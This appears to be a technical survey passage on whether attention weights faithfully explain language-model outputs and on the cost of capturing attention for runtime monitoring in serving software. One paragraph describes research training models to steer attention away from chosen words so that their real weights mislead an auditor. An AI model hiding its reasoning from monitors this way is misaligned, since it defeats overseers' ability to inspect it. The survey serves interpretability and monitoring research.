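A wrong method can produce normal-looking links between steps. In a geometry problem, a model considered only rhombuses aligned with the axes and consistently built on that mistaken restriction. Xu and colleagues found nothing unusual in the links, and StepFlow didn't correct the answer. In another problem, the model dropped an absolute value in step 3 and used the result in steps 4 to 6. StepFlow worsened the error by helping the model carry the wrong result forward.

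## When an attention pattern can be read as an explanation

A statistic can predict errors without showing why they happen. Suppose one head's attention entropy is high on 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A monitor could use that difference even if the head had no influence on the answers, because hard questions might raise the entropy and separately cause errors elsewhere in the model. The claim that scattered attention caused an error is stronger, because it means the answer would have been different if only the head's attention had changed. An AUROC can't establish this, so researchers have to change the attention, or the information it brings in, and observe the output.

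### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common practice of presenting attention weights as the reasons for a model's output. The main models in the paper used a recurrent network, which processes the words of a text one after another, in both directions, and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

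If attention shows which words are responsible for the output, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. The rank correlation between attention and gradient averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler network that processes each word on its own, it was about 0.65 on both.

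Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained models. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste". The search found weights that were highest on "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was medical records that the model classified as diabetic, where a few words determine the classification and changing the weights did change the prediction.

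Much of this probably happens because hidden states mix information from different words. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "was" can carry information from "waste". The more alike the hidden states are, the less the attention weights affect their weighted average. If every hidden state were the same vector, the average would be that vector whatever the weights, because the weights sum to 1.

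Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights came from a separate search on each text, and that no model had produced them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and proposed several tests with better controls.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models with attention fixed to even weights. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights on such a task shows little, since the model doesn't need attention for it. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For records without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between these models, so the large differences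 Jain and Wallace had found for those records were less remarkable.

They then trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, its weights differed from the original's by an average distance of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.906 against the original's 0.902. A real model can therefore produce alternative weights, but making them more different changed the predictions much more than the earlier search had suggested.

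In the last test, a simple network that processes each word separately used the weights. If the adversary's weights described the text as well as the original's, they should help this network just as much. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
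| The simple network's own | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Original model | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Adversary | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on every task except anemia, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original's. Learned attention therefore marks informative words. But the original model may not have relied on those words, so this test doesn't settle whether the weights explain its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They accept that the adversaries are a reason to be cautious about treating attention as a faithful explanation.

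*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also objected to weights that no model had produced, and trained models to keep their attention away from chosen words. The real weights of such a model could mislead an auditor. How easily attention can be manipulated depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the trained adversary on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the adversary failed to produce different attention. A yes-or-no classifier has only one number to match, so its weights can vary much more.

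The 2019 figures come from models with one attention layer just before the output, so they don't apply to current language models, which have hundreds of heads across dozens of layers. The controls are still relevant, as is the problem of mixed hidden states, which grows with every layer.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran a similar experiment on small language models. They added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but on average this had no effect in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and it seemed to do harm in Llama-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances cancelled losses at others. However, inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these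 tokens matter through their hidden states and that how much attention they receive matters little.

The experiment is a fairly weak test of that conclusion. It changed every head at once, so benefits in some heads could have cancelled harm in others. The researchers also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the expected effects were missing at distances of 40 to 90.

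### Attention weight and actual contribution

An attention head adds up value vectors in proportion to its attention weights, so a large weight on a small vector has little effect on the head's output. For example, if a head at the end of a question about who directed *Titanic* attends to two tokens, the token with the larger weight can still contribute less to the output if its value vector is much smaller.

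| | Start token | "Titanic" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Weight × value vector | (0.09, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Length of the result | 0.09 | 0.5 |

A heat map of the weights would make the start token look nine times as important as the title, but the title's contribution is more than five times as long as the start token's. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring importance by this length, computed after the head's output matrix has acted on the value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) makes the same point with an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

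The length of a contribution can also mislead, because its direction determines which answers it favors. Suppose the model's choice between two directors depends on 4x − 3y, which the later layers compute from the head's output (x, y). The title contributes 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.4 = 0 to this value, and the start token contributes 0.36. The title's contribution is longer but has no effect on the choice between the two names, though it might still affect whether the model answers with a name at all.

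Attention sinks also make interventions hard to interpret. If a researcher sets the start token's value vector to zero but keeps the weights, the head's output changes only from (0.39, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4), so the start token looks unimportant. If the researcher instead deletes the token and lets the softmax rescale the remaining weights, the title's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and the output becomes (3, 4), so the start token looks essential. Both results are correct, because the sink contributes almost nothing itself but limits what the other tokens contribute.

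In deeper layers, a position no longer represents only its own word. In "I loved Titanic. Who directed it?", an early head might copy information about the film to the position of "it". If a later head then gives "it" a weight of 0.8 and "Titanic" 0.05, the model appears to have nearly ignored the title, although most of the information that head collected came from the title. Averaging over heads can also hide the title's influence, since a weight of 0.9 in one head out of 32 becomes 0.028 if the other heads give the title no weight.

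### Hiding the parts of an image that a model attends to

Mann and colleagues tested whether vision–language models need the image regions they attend to. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. However, the sharpness of the models' attention didn't predict whether their answers were correct. Both results can hold because a model can attend to the information it needs and still process it incorrectly in later steps.

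Mann and colleagues don't report the effect of masking random patches, so some of the drop could come simply from damaging the image. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes that comparison for a model with a component that selects image regions. On V* Bench, masking the regions with the most attention lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. If random masking also lowered accuracy by about 6 points for LLaVA and PaliGemma, only 2 to 5 points of their drops would be due to the choice of patches. This is just an illustration, because the models and tests are different.

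Masked images may also be unlike anything in a model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution (a set of importance scores for parts of the input). The scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. Masking with gray squares probably fails the second condition for most vision–language models.

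Even a well-controlled masking test shows only that the model uses a region. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the model attended to the right part of an image but gave the wrong attribute in its text. Masking might confirm that the model used this part, but it wouldn't explain why the model described it wrongly.

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares attention with other ways of finding the image region an answer is based on. Its own method, which doesn't use attention, cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns and prompts the model with each strip alone to say whether the object in question is there. The score for each cell is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column.

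One test on Qwen3-VL-4B had the model point to an object and measured the chance that a map scored the cell containing that point above a random cell. The other test grayed out the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells and counted how many correct answers to questions about text in images changed.

| Map | AUROC at the model's own point | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 49% |
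| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.66 | 37% |
| Attention in the "best" layer | 0.38 | 19% |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.46 | 18% |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.46 | 10% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8% |

Attention sinks probably explain the scores below 0.5. Most of the attention fell on the same irrelevant patches whatever the question was, so the map barely changed. The "best" layer did worse than the last one at the model's own point. This suggests that the researchers chose it by some other measure, and that a different layer might have scored higher. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the "best" layer reached 0.63.

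Graying out the most attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as graying out random ones, so even these crude maps contain some information about what the model uses. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, the maps did no better than random. The method in the gradients row starts from the same attention weights but also takes into account how much each one affects the output, and it changed about twice as many answers as the weights alone. The comparison covers whole layers, so it doesn't show how well a few carefully chosen heads would do.

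### Accumulated attention and demonstrated use

Some software treats attention as a measure of importance in order to save memory. A model stores a key and a value for every earlier token, and when space runs out, a method called H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Eviction as Estimation*, compared this with what they call demonstrated utility, which waits for a while and counts only attention from positions where the model then predicted the next token correctly:

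utility of token k = Σ a(t, k) over later positions t with a correct prediction

In a controlled test, Qwen2.5-7B had to combine two facts that were mixed with fourteen irrelevant ones. When it reasoned correctly, demonstrated utility ranked both facts among the top few about 80% of the time. Accumulated attention did so about 10% of the time, which is close to chance, since a random order would put both in the top five 8% of the time.

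The advantage mostly disappeared on tests that Vemula and Gajula hadn't designed. With a quarter of the memory, their method scored 0.293 on HotpotQA, against 0.316 for H2O. In long conversations it scored 0.147, against 0.176. The tests used only 40 questions and eight conversations. The researchers attribute the result to the model's accuracy on ordinary text. It predicts 85% to 90% of tokens correctly, so counting attention only from positions where it was correct removes very little. If a token receives 20 units of attention and 18 come from correct predictions, its score falls by a tenth, and so do the scores of most other tokens.

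If the filter changes so little, it may not be the main reason for the gap in the controlled test either. Timing may matter more, since the researchers measured demonstrated utility while the model was reasoning about the question. Demonstrated utility is still a sum of attention weights, so a model can attend heavily to a token and then predict correctly without the prediction depending on that token. Only removing the token would show whether the prediction depended on it.

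### Switching off heads

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, perturb attention heads directly. Their method, ASMI, takes a finished answer and recomputes its token probabilities 40 times. Each time, it switches off every head in one layer with a probability of 15%, which removes about five of 32 heads. The attention weights in that layer stay as they were, and only what the heads contribute to the hidden state changes. ASMI then measures how much the 40 versions disagree:

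disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose one version of the model gives "garden" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1, and another version gives the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0.37. If both versions gave an even split, the model would be just as uncertain overall, but the disagreement would be 0. The main variant of ASMI also reduces the score when the competing words are similar, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

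A fragile answer is one with high disagreement. On BabiQA, a set of short stories about where people and objects are, Kim and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's answers at the median confidence and the median fragility. Confident answers were wrong 31% of the time if they were fragile and 10% of the time otherwise.

The next table starts with the more confident half of the answers and shows the effect of discarding half of them. The last row gives the share of highly fragile tokens that changed when Kim and colleagues switched off the eight heads that most affected each one. The CoQA questions are about a passage, while the TriviaQA questions came without documents.

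| | BabiQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among confident answers | 16.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| Errors after discarding the more fragile half | 5.6% | 7.2% | 14.7% |
| Errors after discarding the half with higher token entropy | 9.2% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Fragile tokens changed by switching off eight heads | 42% | 43% | 63% |

The heads had the largest effect on TriviaQA, where fragility was less useful than plain token entropy. After Kim and colleagues accounted for confidence and entropy, what remained of the fragility score predicted TriviaQA errors no better than chance. They favor the explanation that feed-forward networks store most remembered facts and attention heads only retrieve them. A head that retrieves a wrong birthplace can be as important to the answer as one that retrieves the right one. So even when a head causes an answer, its influence may not show whether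 the answer is wrong.

At most 1% of the least fragile tokens changed when the researchers switched off their most influential heads. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of fragility, which is based on how much predictions change when heads are off. The evidence that supplied text makes the difference is also weaker than it appears in the table. When Kim and colleagues removed the passages from another reading test, ASMI trailed confidence by 0.054 on the prediction rejection ratio, up only from 0.034 with the passages, and the confidence intervals overlap.

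Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, try to identify the heads that produce confident errors. They group a model's multiple-choice answers by correctness and confidence, usually with fewer than 50 examples in total. For each group, they scale every head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. They train the gates twice, once favoring closed gates (toward 0) and once favoring open gates (toward 1). A head whose gate stays open both times supports the answers in that group.

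The method then switches off typically six to eight heads for all questions. It chooses them from the heads that support confident wrong answers and the heads that don't support confident right ones. On five multiple-choice tests, this improved calibration and left accuracy about the same. The result is a step towards explanation because it connects particular heads to the model's behavior. But anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will improve its calibration, so better calibration alone doesn't show that these heads caused the errors. The gates also act on a head's whole output and don't show which tokens it attended to.

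### Sparse and linear attention

Some attention designs give many tokens a weight of exactly zero. Jain and Wallace considered these designs promising because the words a model selects are then responsible for its output by construction. This holds when the selection acts directly on the input words. In a deep transformer, a zero weight rules out only the direct route through one head, and the token's information may still arrive through another position. Many sparse designs also restrict each head in advance to certain tokens, such as the most recent 4,000, so a zero outside that range is not evidence that the token is irrelevant.

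Linear attention replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function that transforms queries and keys. The sums over earlier tokens can then be kept as running totals:

S(i) = Σ φ(k(j)) v(j)ᵀ and z(i) = Σ φ(k(j)), for j up to i

output(i) = φ(q(i)) S(i) / (φ(q(i)) · z(i))

The model updates S and z at each token and never computes an attention map, but a researcher who saves the keys can still recover the weights. If φ(q) is (1, 1) and two earlier tokens have φ(k) of (2, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If φ can produce negative numbers, some weights may be negative or greater than 1, and the usual entropy is then undefined. Some variants also fade or overwrite S, so a token's influence depends on the tokens that follow it. In models that combine linear and ordinary attention layers,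 the available maps show only part of how information moves from the question to the answer.

### Conditions for reading attention as an explanation

Suppose a researcher claims that a model named the wrong director because an attention head gave too little weight to the film's title. The claim needs support on five points.

1. The researcher has identified the head and the tokens. An average over a layer can't support a claim about one head, and in a deep layer the researcher also has to check that the title's position still carries information about the film.

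2. The contribution matters as well as the weight. The researcher multiplies the weight by the value vector and checks whether the result favors the right director over the wrong one.

3. An intervention has the predicted effect. Raising the title's weight in that head should correct the answer, and lowering it on questions the model gets right should cause similar errors. Copying the weights from a similar question that the model answers correctly is probably a better test than setting them to zero, because it keeps the model closer to conditions it met in training.

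4. The effect is larger than a baseline. The same change to random heads, or to other words in the question, should correct fewer answers. The researcher also needs to compare questions of similar length and difficulty, and to check that the model does worse when the head's attention is fixed to even weights.

5. The architecture makes the weights meaningful. In an ordinary softmax head they are shares of a total. In GPT-OSS, part of that total goes to no token, and in linear attention the researcher has to reconstruct the weights and confirm that they behave like shares at all.

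## The cost of capturing attention while a model runs

Every method so far uses attention weights, but the software that runs language models at full speed discards each weight right after using it. Most researchers therefore use slower software that returns complete attention maps, which works well for experiments on short questions. A company that wants to check answers in a live service has to modify the fast software or run each text through the model again, and AUROC doesn't measure the extra engineering or computation.

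### How much space the maps take

Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in total, according to the model dimensions that Ostmeier and colleagues list. For a text of 12,000 tokens, with 2 bytes per weight, its attention maps take

448 × 12,000 × 12,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 129 GB

The model takes about 3.4 GB at the same precision. Leaving out the half that the causal mask sets to zero would reduce the maps to about 65 GB. The table compares this with smaller records of the same text.

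| What is stored | 12,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full maps, all heads | 129 GB | 516 GB |
| Maps without the masked half | 65 GB | 258 GB |
| Full maps, one layer in five | 28 GB | 111 GB |
| Queries and keys, all heads | up to 2.8 GB | up to 5.5 GB |
| Hidden states, all layers | 1.4 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Hidden states, last layer | 49 MB | 98 MB |
| A 256 by 256 grid per head | 59 MB | 59 MB |
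| One number per head | 0.9 KB | 0.9 KB |

Short texts need little memory. A trivia question with 340 tokens, including the model's reasoning and answer, needs only about 0.1 GB for all 448 maps. A method that uses little memory in a study of trivia can therefore be impractical for long solutions.

Storing captured data reduces the number of requests a serving program can handle at once, even when there is enough memory, because the program would otherwise use that memory for more requests. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured this effect in *ORIGAMI* using monitoring tools that read hidden states and took up 11.5 GB on each graphics processor. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model handled about 35 requests at a time with the tools active, and about 50 after the researchers switched them off and released their memory.

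Many methods don't need all the maps at once. When a model generates text, each head produces one new row of weights per token. At 12,000 tokens, the new rows from all 448 heads take about 11 MB together, compared with the 129 GB needed to keep every row. A program could therefore compute an entropy from each row and then discard it.

### How FlashAttention avoids storing the maps

A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Standard attention writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to combine the value vectors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that the scores and the weights each take 4.3 GB for a layer with 32 heads and a text of 8,192 tokens. The processor spends much of its time moving this data.

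*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a method that splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the on-chip memory. It finishes with one block of scores before computing the next, so it never stores the full table of scores. The result is exact, and according to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), the original method ran two to four times as fast as well-optimized standard attention. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, but the memory grows only in proportion to it, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes.

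The difficulty is that a softmax weight depends on the sum over all the scores in its row, and the program has only some of them at any moment. FlashAttention solves this with a running softmax. For each row it keeps the largest score so far (m), a sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a partial output (o). When a new block arrives, it updates all three:

m′ = the larger of m and the highest score in the block

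ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) × o + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

The sums run over the tokens in the new block. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent. The factor exp(m − m′) rescales the earlier totals whenever the new block contains a higher score. After the last block, o/ℓ is the head's output.

Suppose a row has scores of 0, 0, 1.95 and 0, processed in two blocks of two. After the first block, m is 0 and ℓ is 2, so each of the first two tokens seems to have a weight of 0.5. The second block raises m to 1.95. The old sum shrinks to 2 × 0.142 = 0.285, the new block adds 1 + 0.142, and ℓ becomes 1.427. The first two weights are now 0.142/1.427, or 0.1 each, and the third is 0.7. By the time the program has the correct total, it has already discarded the exponentials from the first block.

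vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, use methods of this kind by default, so neither has attention maps that a monitor could copy.

### Statistics that need only one pass

Many attention statistics can be computed without storing the individual weights. A modified attention kernel (the GPU program that computes attention) could keep one more running total per row, correct it the same way as ℓ, and output the statistic at the end.

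| Statistic | Extra total for each row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | None | 1/ℓ |
| Share of weight on a span, such as the prompt | g = Σ exp(sⱼ − m) over the span | g/ℓ |
| Shannon entropy | t = Σ exp(sⱼ − m) sⱼ | m + log ℓ − t/ℓ |
| 2-Rényi entropy | u = Σ exp(2(sⱼ − m)) | 2 log ℓ − log u |
| A token's weight on itself | Its own score s | exp(s − m)/ℓ |

The entropy formula follows from log pⱼ = sⱼ − m − log ℓ. For the example row, t is 1.95, so the Shannon entropy is 1.95 + 0.356 − 1.95/1.427, or about 0.94, which matches the value computed directly from the weights. The total u needs the square of the correction factor because its exponentials are squared.

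These totals are enough to compute Head Entropy, van Dijk's divergence, the lookback ratio and the diagonal score. They would also give the weight on the preceding token that RAUQ uses, since that weight depends only on a single score and ℓ.

The average attention that a token receives, which LapEigvals and SinkProbe use, is harder to get. Computing it requires summing a column of the attention map, and each weight in the column comes from a different row with its own ℓ. By the time the program finishes a row, it has discarded the exponentials it would need to add that row's weights to the columns. It could save one number per row, m + log ℓ, and recompute the scores in a second pass. For 12,000 tokens, those numbers take about 11 MB at 2 bytes each. The second pass repeats the query-key products but not the work on value vectors, so it adds roughly half of attention's original arithmetic.

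Computing the entropy of a head-averaged map, as Mann and colleagues did, also requires a second pass, because a kernel normally processes heads separately. Xu and colleagues' gradient-weighted measure takes even more computation, because it requires a backward pass through the model.

The grid in Gnosis falls in between. If each cell holds an average, a row of the grid is 256 span shares, which a kernel could collect in one pass. But the cell borders depend on the final length of the text, which is unknown while the model is writing, so a program would have to collect shares over short spans and merge them at the end.

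### FlashInspect

Blum and colleagues built FlashInspect, a modified kernel for vLLM that exports only the attention weights above a threshold τ. Since the weights in a row sum to 1, at most 1/τ of them can exceed the threshold. With τ = 0.01 and 12,000 tokens, a head exports at most 1.2 million weights, compared with 144 million in the full map.

FlashInspect must select weights before it has the final sum. It keeps every token whose provisional weight exceeds τ, and a second small kernel removes those whose final weight is too low. Provisional weights can only fall as more tokens arrive, so the first step keeps every token whose final weight exceeds τ. In the example row with τ = 0.3, the first two tokens enter the list with provisional weights of 0.5, but the second kernel removes them because their final weights are 0.1, which leaves only the third.

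The provisional list can be longer than the final one, so Blum and colleagues reserved 16 times as much space. If that space runs out, FlashInspect marks the request's output as incomplete. This never happened in their experiments, probably partly because of attention sinks. If the first token ends up with 0.8 of the weight, ℓ is already close to its final value after the first block, and no later provisional weight can be more than 1.25 times its final one.

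The threshold works well for CHARM, the graph method of Frasca and colleagues, which uses only strong links, but less well for other statistics. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on one token and spreads the other 0.3 over many tokens, all below 0.01. The exported list contains only the 0.7, whether the rest covers 31 tokens, for a Shannon entropy of 1.64, or 11,999 tokens, for an entropy of 3.43. The 2-Rényi entropy is about 0.71 in both cases, so Head Entropy could work from such a list for heads with a strong sink, but not for heads where no weight reaches the threshold. The diagonal score would often fail because the weight a token puts on itself may be very small.

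The researchers timed FlashInspect on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000. It reduced throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) by 5.2% and raised the average time between tokens by 4.9%. Computing the scores again separately reduced throughput by 19.9% and raised the time between tokens by 22.7%. In the paper's illustration of the system, FlashInspect runs in 8 of the model's 32 layers. If the timing test used the same eight, reading all 32 could slow the model considerably more.

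### Glassbox

Glassbox, which vLLM (2026) describes in a preview copy of a blog post, is a plug-in that computes summaries of attention at chosen intervals, such as every 32 tokens. Its code is public. Some of the summaries are singular values, which show whether one pattern dominates a matrix or several share it. Algorithms can find the largest singular values by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors, without forming the matrix itself. The scores before the softmax (apart from a constant) are S = QKᵀ, where the rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys, so

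S v = Q (Kᵀ v)

For 12,000 tokens and vectors with 128 entries, computing S takes about 18 billion multiplications. Computing Kᵀv and then multiplying the result by Q takes about 3 million.

The shortcut uses the full square of scores, including those for later tokens that the causal mask removes, so its singular values describe a somewhat different matrix from the one the model uses. It also doesn't work after the softmax, because the exponential of a product of matrices can't be split into two thin factors. For the weights themselves, Glassbox runs a FlashAttention-style kernel with other vectors in place of the value vectors. This avoids storing the attention map, but the arithmetic for each pass still grows with the square of the text's length.

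In an example with a 125-million-parameter model, the ratio between the two largest singular values for one head in layer 1 stayed at about 14 throughout the text, probably because the head attends by position. Layer 7 was less consistent. After 64 tokens, an earlier preview by vLLM gave a ratio of 2.07 and described the layer as gradually settling on one direction. The later copy gives 1.32 for the same model and prompt, and describes the layer as having no dominant direction. Such measurements need to be repeated before anyone builds a detector on them.

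The post reports no overhead measurements and lists them as future work. Its command for live serving also turns off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the GPU can replay without waiting for the CPU. Blum and colleagues show that working without CUDA graphs can slow generation considerably. Two research tools that do so, NNsight and TransformerLens, increased the time between tokens by 154% and 443% respectively when they changed the hidden states of a single layer. ORIGAMI made the same change with CUDA graphs on and increased the time by 1.2%.

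### vLLM-Hook

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's plug-in, which saves the queries and keys of selected heads and computes their attention weights afterwards, without changing the attention kernel. For n tokens, one head's full attention map has n² entries, while its queries and keys together have 2 × n × d, where d is the length of each vector. At 12,000 tokens and d = 128, the queries and keys take up about 1/47 as much space as the full map.

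*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports timings for a detector of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Granite-3.1-8B took 1.060 seconds without the detector, 1.072 seconds with it (about 1% longer), and 1.153 seconds when a second call to the model did the checking (about 9% longer).

The 1% figure, however, is for capturing very little attention. The published settings for this detector list 41 heads and save only the query of the prompt's last token, which gives 41 rows of weights. Head Entropy on Qwen3-1.7B reads 3,136 rows for a seven-token trivia answer and 134,400 for a 300-token solution. Ko, Fang and colleagues warn that capturing too many internal values can slow a service significantly. They say version 1 of the plug-in, which keeps CUDA graphs on, has a small effect on generation speed, but they give no figure.

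### Models with more than one kind of attention memory

Attention is harder to capture in newer models because their layers may store earlier tokens in different ways. Some layers keep an ordinary cache of keys and values, some compress it, some select a few entries to attend to, and some carry a single running state forward. Attention entropy over 512 selected blocks of text isn't comparable with entropy over all 12,000 tokens, and a layer with a running state doesn't directly produce attention weights.

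*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu et al., 2026) describes probes for all four kinds and reports tests on six models. The team built the probes to detect damaged memory rather than wrong answers, after a corrupted cache disrupted one of its services in June 2026 while the model kept writing normally. The measurements still apply here because the probes read attention data inside a working service.

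The same kind of monitoring slowed models by very different amounts depending on the setup. With one request at a time, no CUDA graphs and every call sampled, the probes increased running time by 113%. With many simultaneous requests and one call in 64 sampled, throughput fell by 3.9%, which was within the normal variation between runs. Sampling one call in 16 reduced throughput by 19.6% and made the slowest waits for a first token 141% longer. With CUDA graphs on, a probe in one of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers slowed the model by 0.9%, again within normal variation, and probes in all 28 layers slowed it by 10.2%.

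Wei and colleagues also found that three of their probes finished normally and gave plausible but wrong numbers. One overwrote its own records from layer to layer, another read memory that contained no valid data, and the third was attached to code that the model never used. Anyone adding attention capture to a serving program should first compare the captured values with full attention maps on short texts.

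The next table collects the measurements for tools that read attention data during serving.

| What the tool reads | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights above a threshold (FlashInspect) | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% lower throughput |
| Scores computed again separately | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% lower throughput |
| 41 rows of attention (vLLM-Hook) | Granite-3.1-8B | 1% longer running time |
| Attention memory in 1 of 28 layers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% lower throughput |
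| Attention memory in all 28 layers | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% lower throughput |

The two overheads near 1% come from tools that read a few heads or a single layer. A method that needs every head, as Head Entropy does before a probe has selected some, would probably have an overhead closer to 5% or 10%.

### Is the overhead negligible?

Ghasemabadi and Niu report that Gnosis takes 25 milliseconds to judge an answer, whether answers are limited to 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took 930 milliseconds at the lower limit and 2,465 at the higher one, so they describe Gnosis as 37 and 99 times faster.

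The reported 25 milliseconds almost certainly leaves out the time needed to get the attention maps and shrink them. A text that is twice as long has four times as many attention weights, so shrinking its maps should take about four times as long, yet the reported time doesn't change. At 24,000 tokens, the maps from one layer in five take up 111 GB. An A100 processor reads about 2,000 GB per second, so just reading them from memory would take about 55 milliseconds.

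Gnosis's published software scores an answer only after it is finished, which suggests that it runs the answer through the model a second time. If the time for a pass is proportional to model size, a pass through Qwen3-1.7B would take about 200 milliseconds, compared with 930 for the reward model. Gnosis would then take about 225 milliseconds including the second pass, which is about four times faster than the reward model instead of 37 times. With standard attention, the second pass would be slower than this estimate because it would have to store attention maps, which the reward model never does.

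Even so, a second pass may add little to the time it takes to write a long answer. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs two minutes for 12,000 tokens, and a second pass of 0.2 seconds adds less than 0.2%. The second pass is much faster because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Memory is the tighter limit. The software would have to shrink the maps one layer at a time, and a single layer takes 4.6 GB at 12,000 tokens and 18 GB at 24,000. The second pass also adds proportionally more time when a long document comes with a one-word answer, since most of the original work was a parallel pass too.

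Ostmeier and colleagues say that Head Entropy adds less than 1% overhead to running the model. This is right if overhead is measured in arithmetic operations. With vectors of 128 entries, a head needs about 256 operations to compute each score and another 256 to apply the weight to a value vector. Squaring the weight and adding the square to a total takes two more operations, or 0.4% of attention's arithmetic. The share of the whole model's arithmetic is smaller because the model also runs feed-forward networks.

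But the 1% is relative to a forward pass whose memory grows with the square of the text's length, so that pass already holds the attention maps. The published procedure also starts from the full set of maps. Switching from FlashAttention to standard attention to get them could make attention take two to four times as long, and the 1% doesn't include that. A kernel that adds up u as it runs would avoid the switch and might well stay near 1%, since it writes only one extra number per row. Its speed still has to be measured, because it depends on memory use and scheduling as well as arithmetic.

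### Cheaper and dearer alternatives

Hidden states are easier to capture than attention weights. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods that read or change a model's internals, and found that attention weights were the only values these methods needed that the fast software doesn't already write to memory. Hidden states are also smaller. For one layer, full attention maps are larger than the hidden states by a factor of

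(number of tokens × number of heads) / length of the hidden state

which is 94 for Qwen3-1.7B at 12,000 tokens.

Hidden states still take up space when a method keeps them for every token. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. The vLLM feature described there saves hidden states only for the prompt, so a monitor that needs them for the answer has to send the finished answer back as part of a new prompt. IBM's plug-in avoids the extra GPU memory that this feature needs. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* documentation, its delay also doesn't grow with prompt length when a probe uses only the last token.

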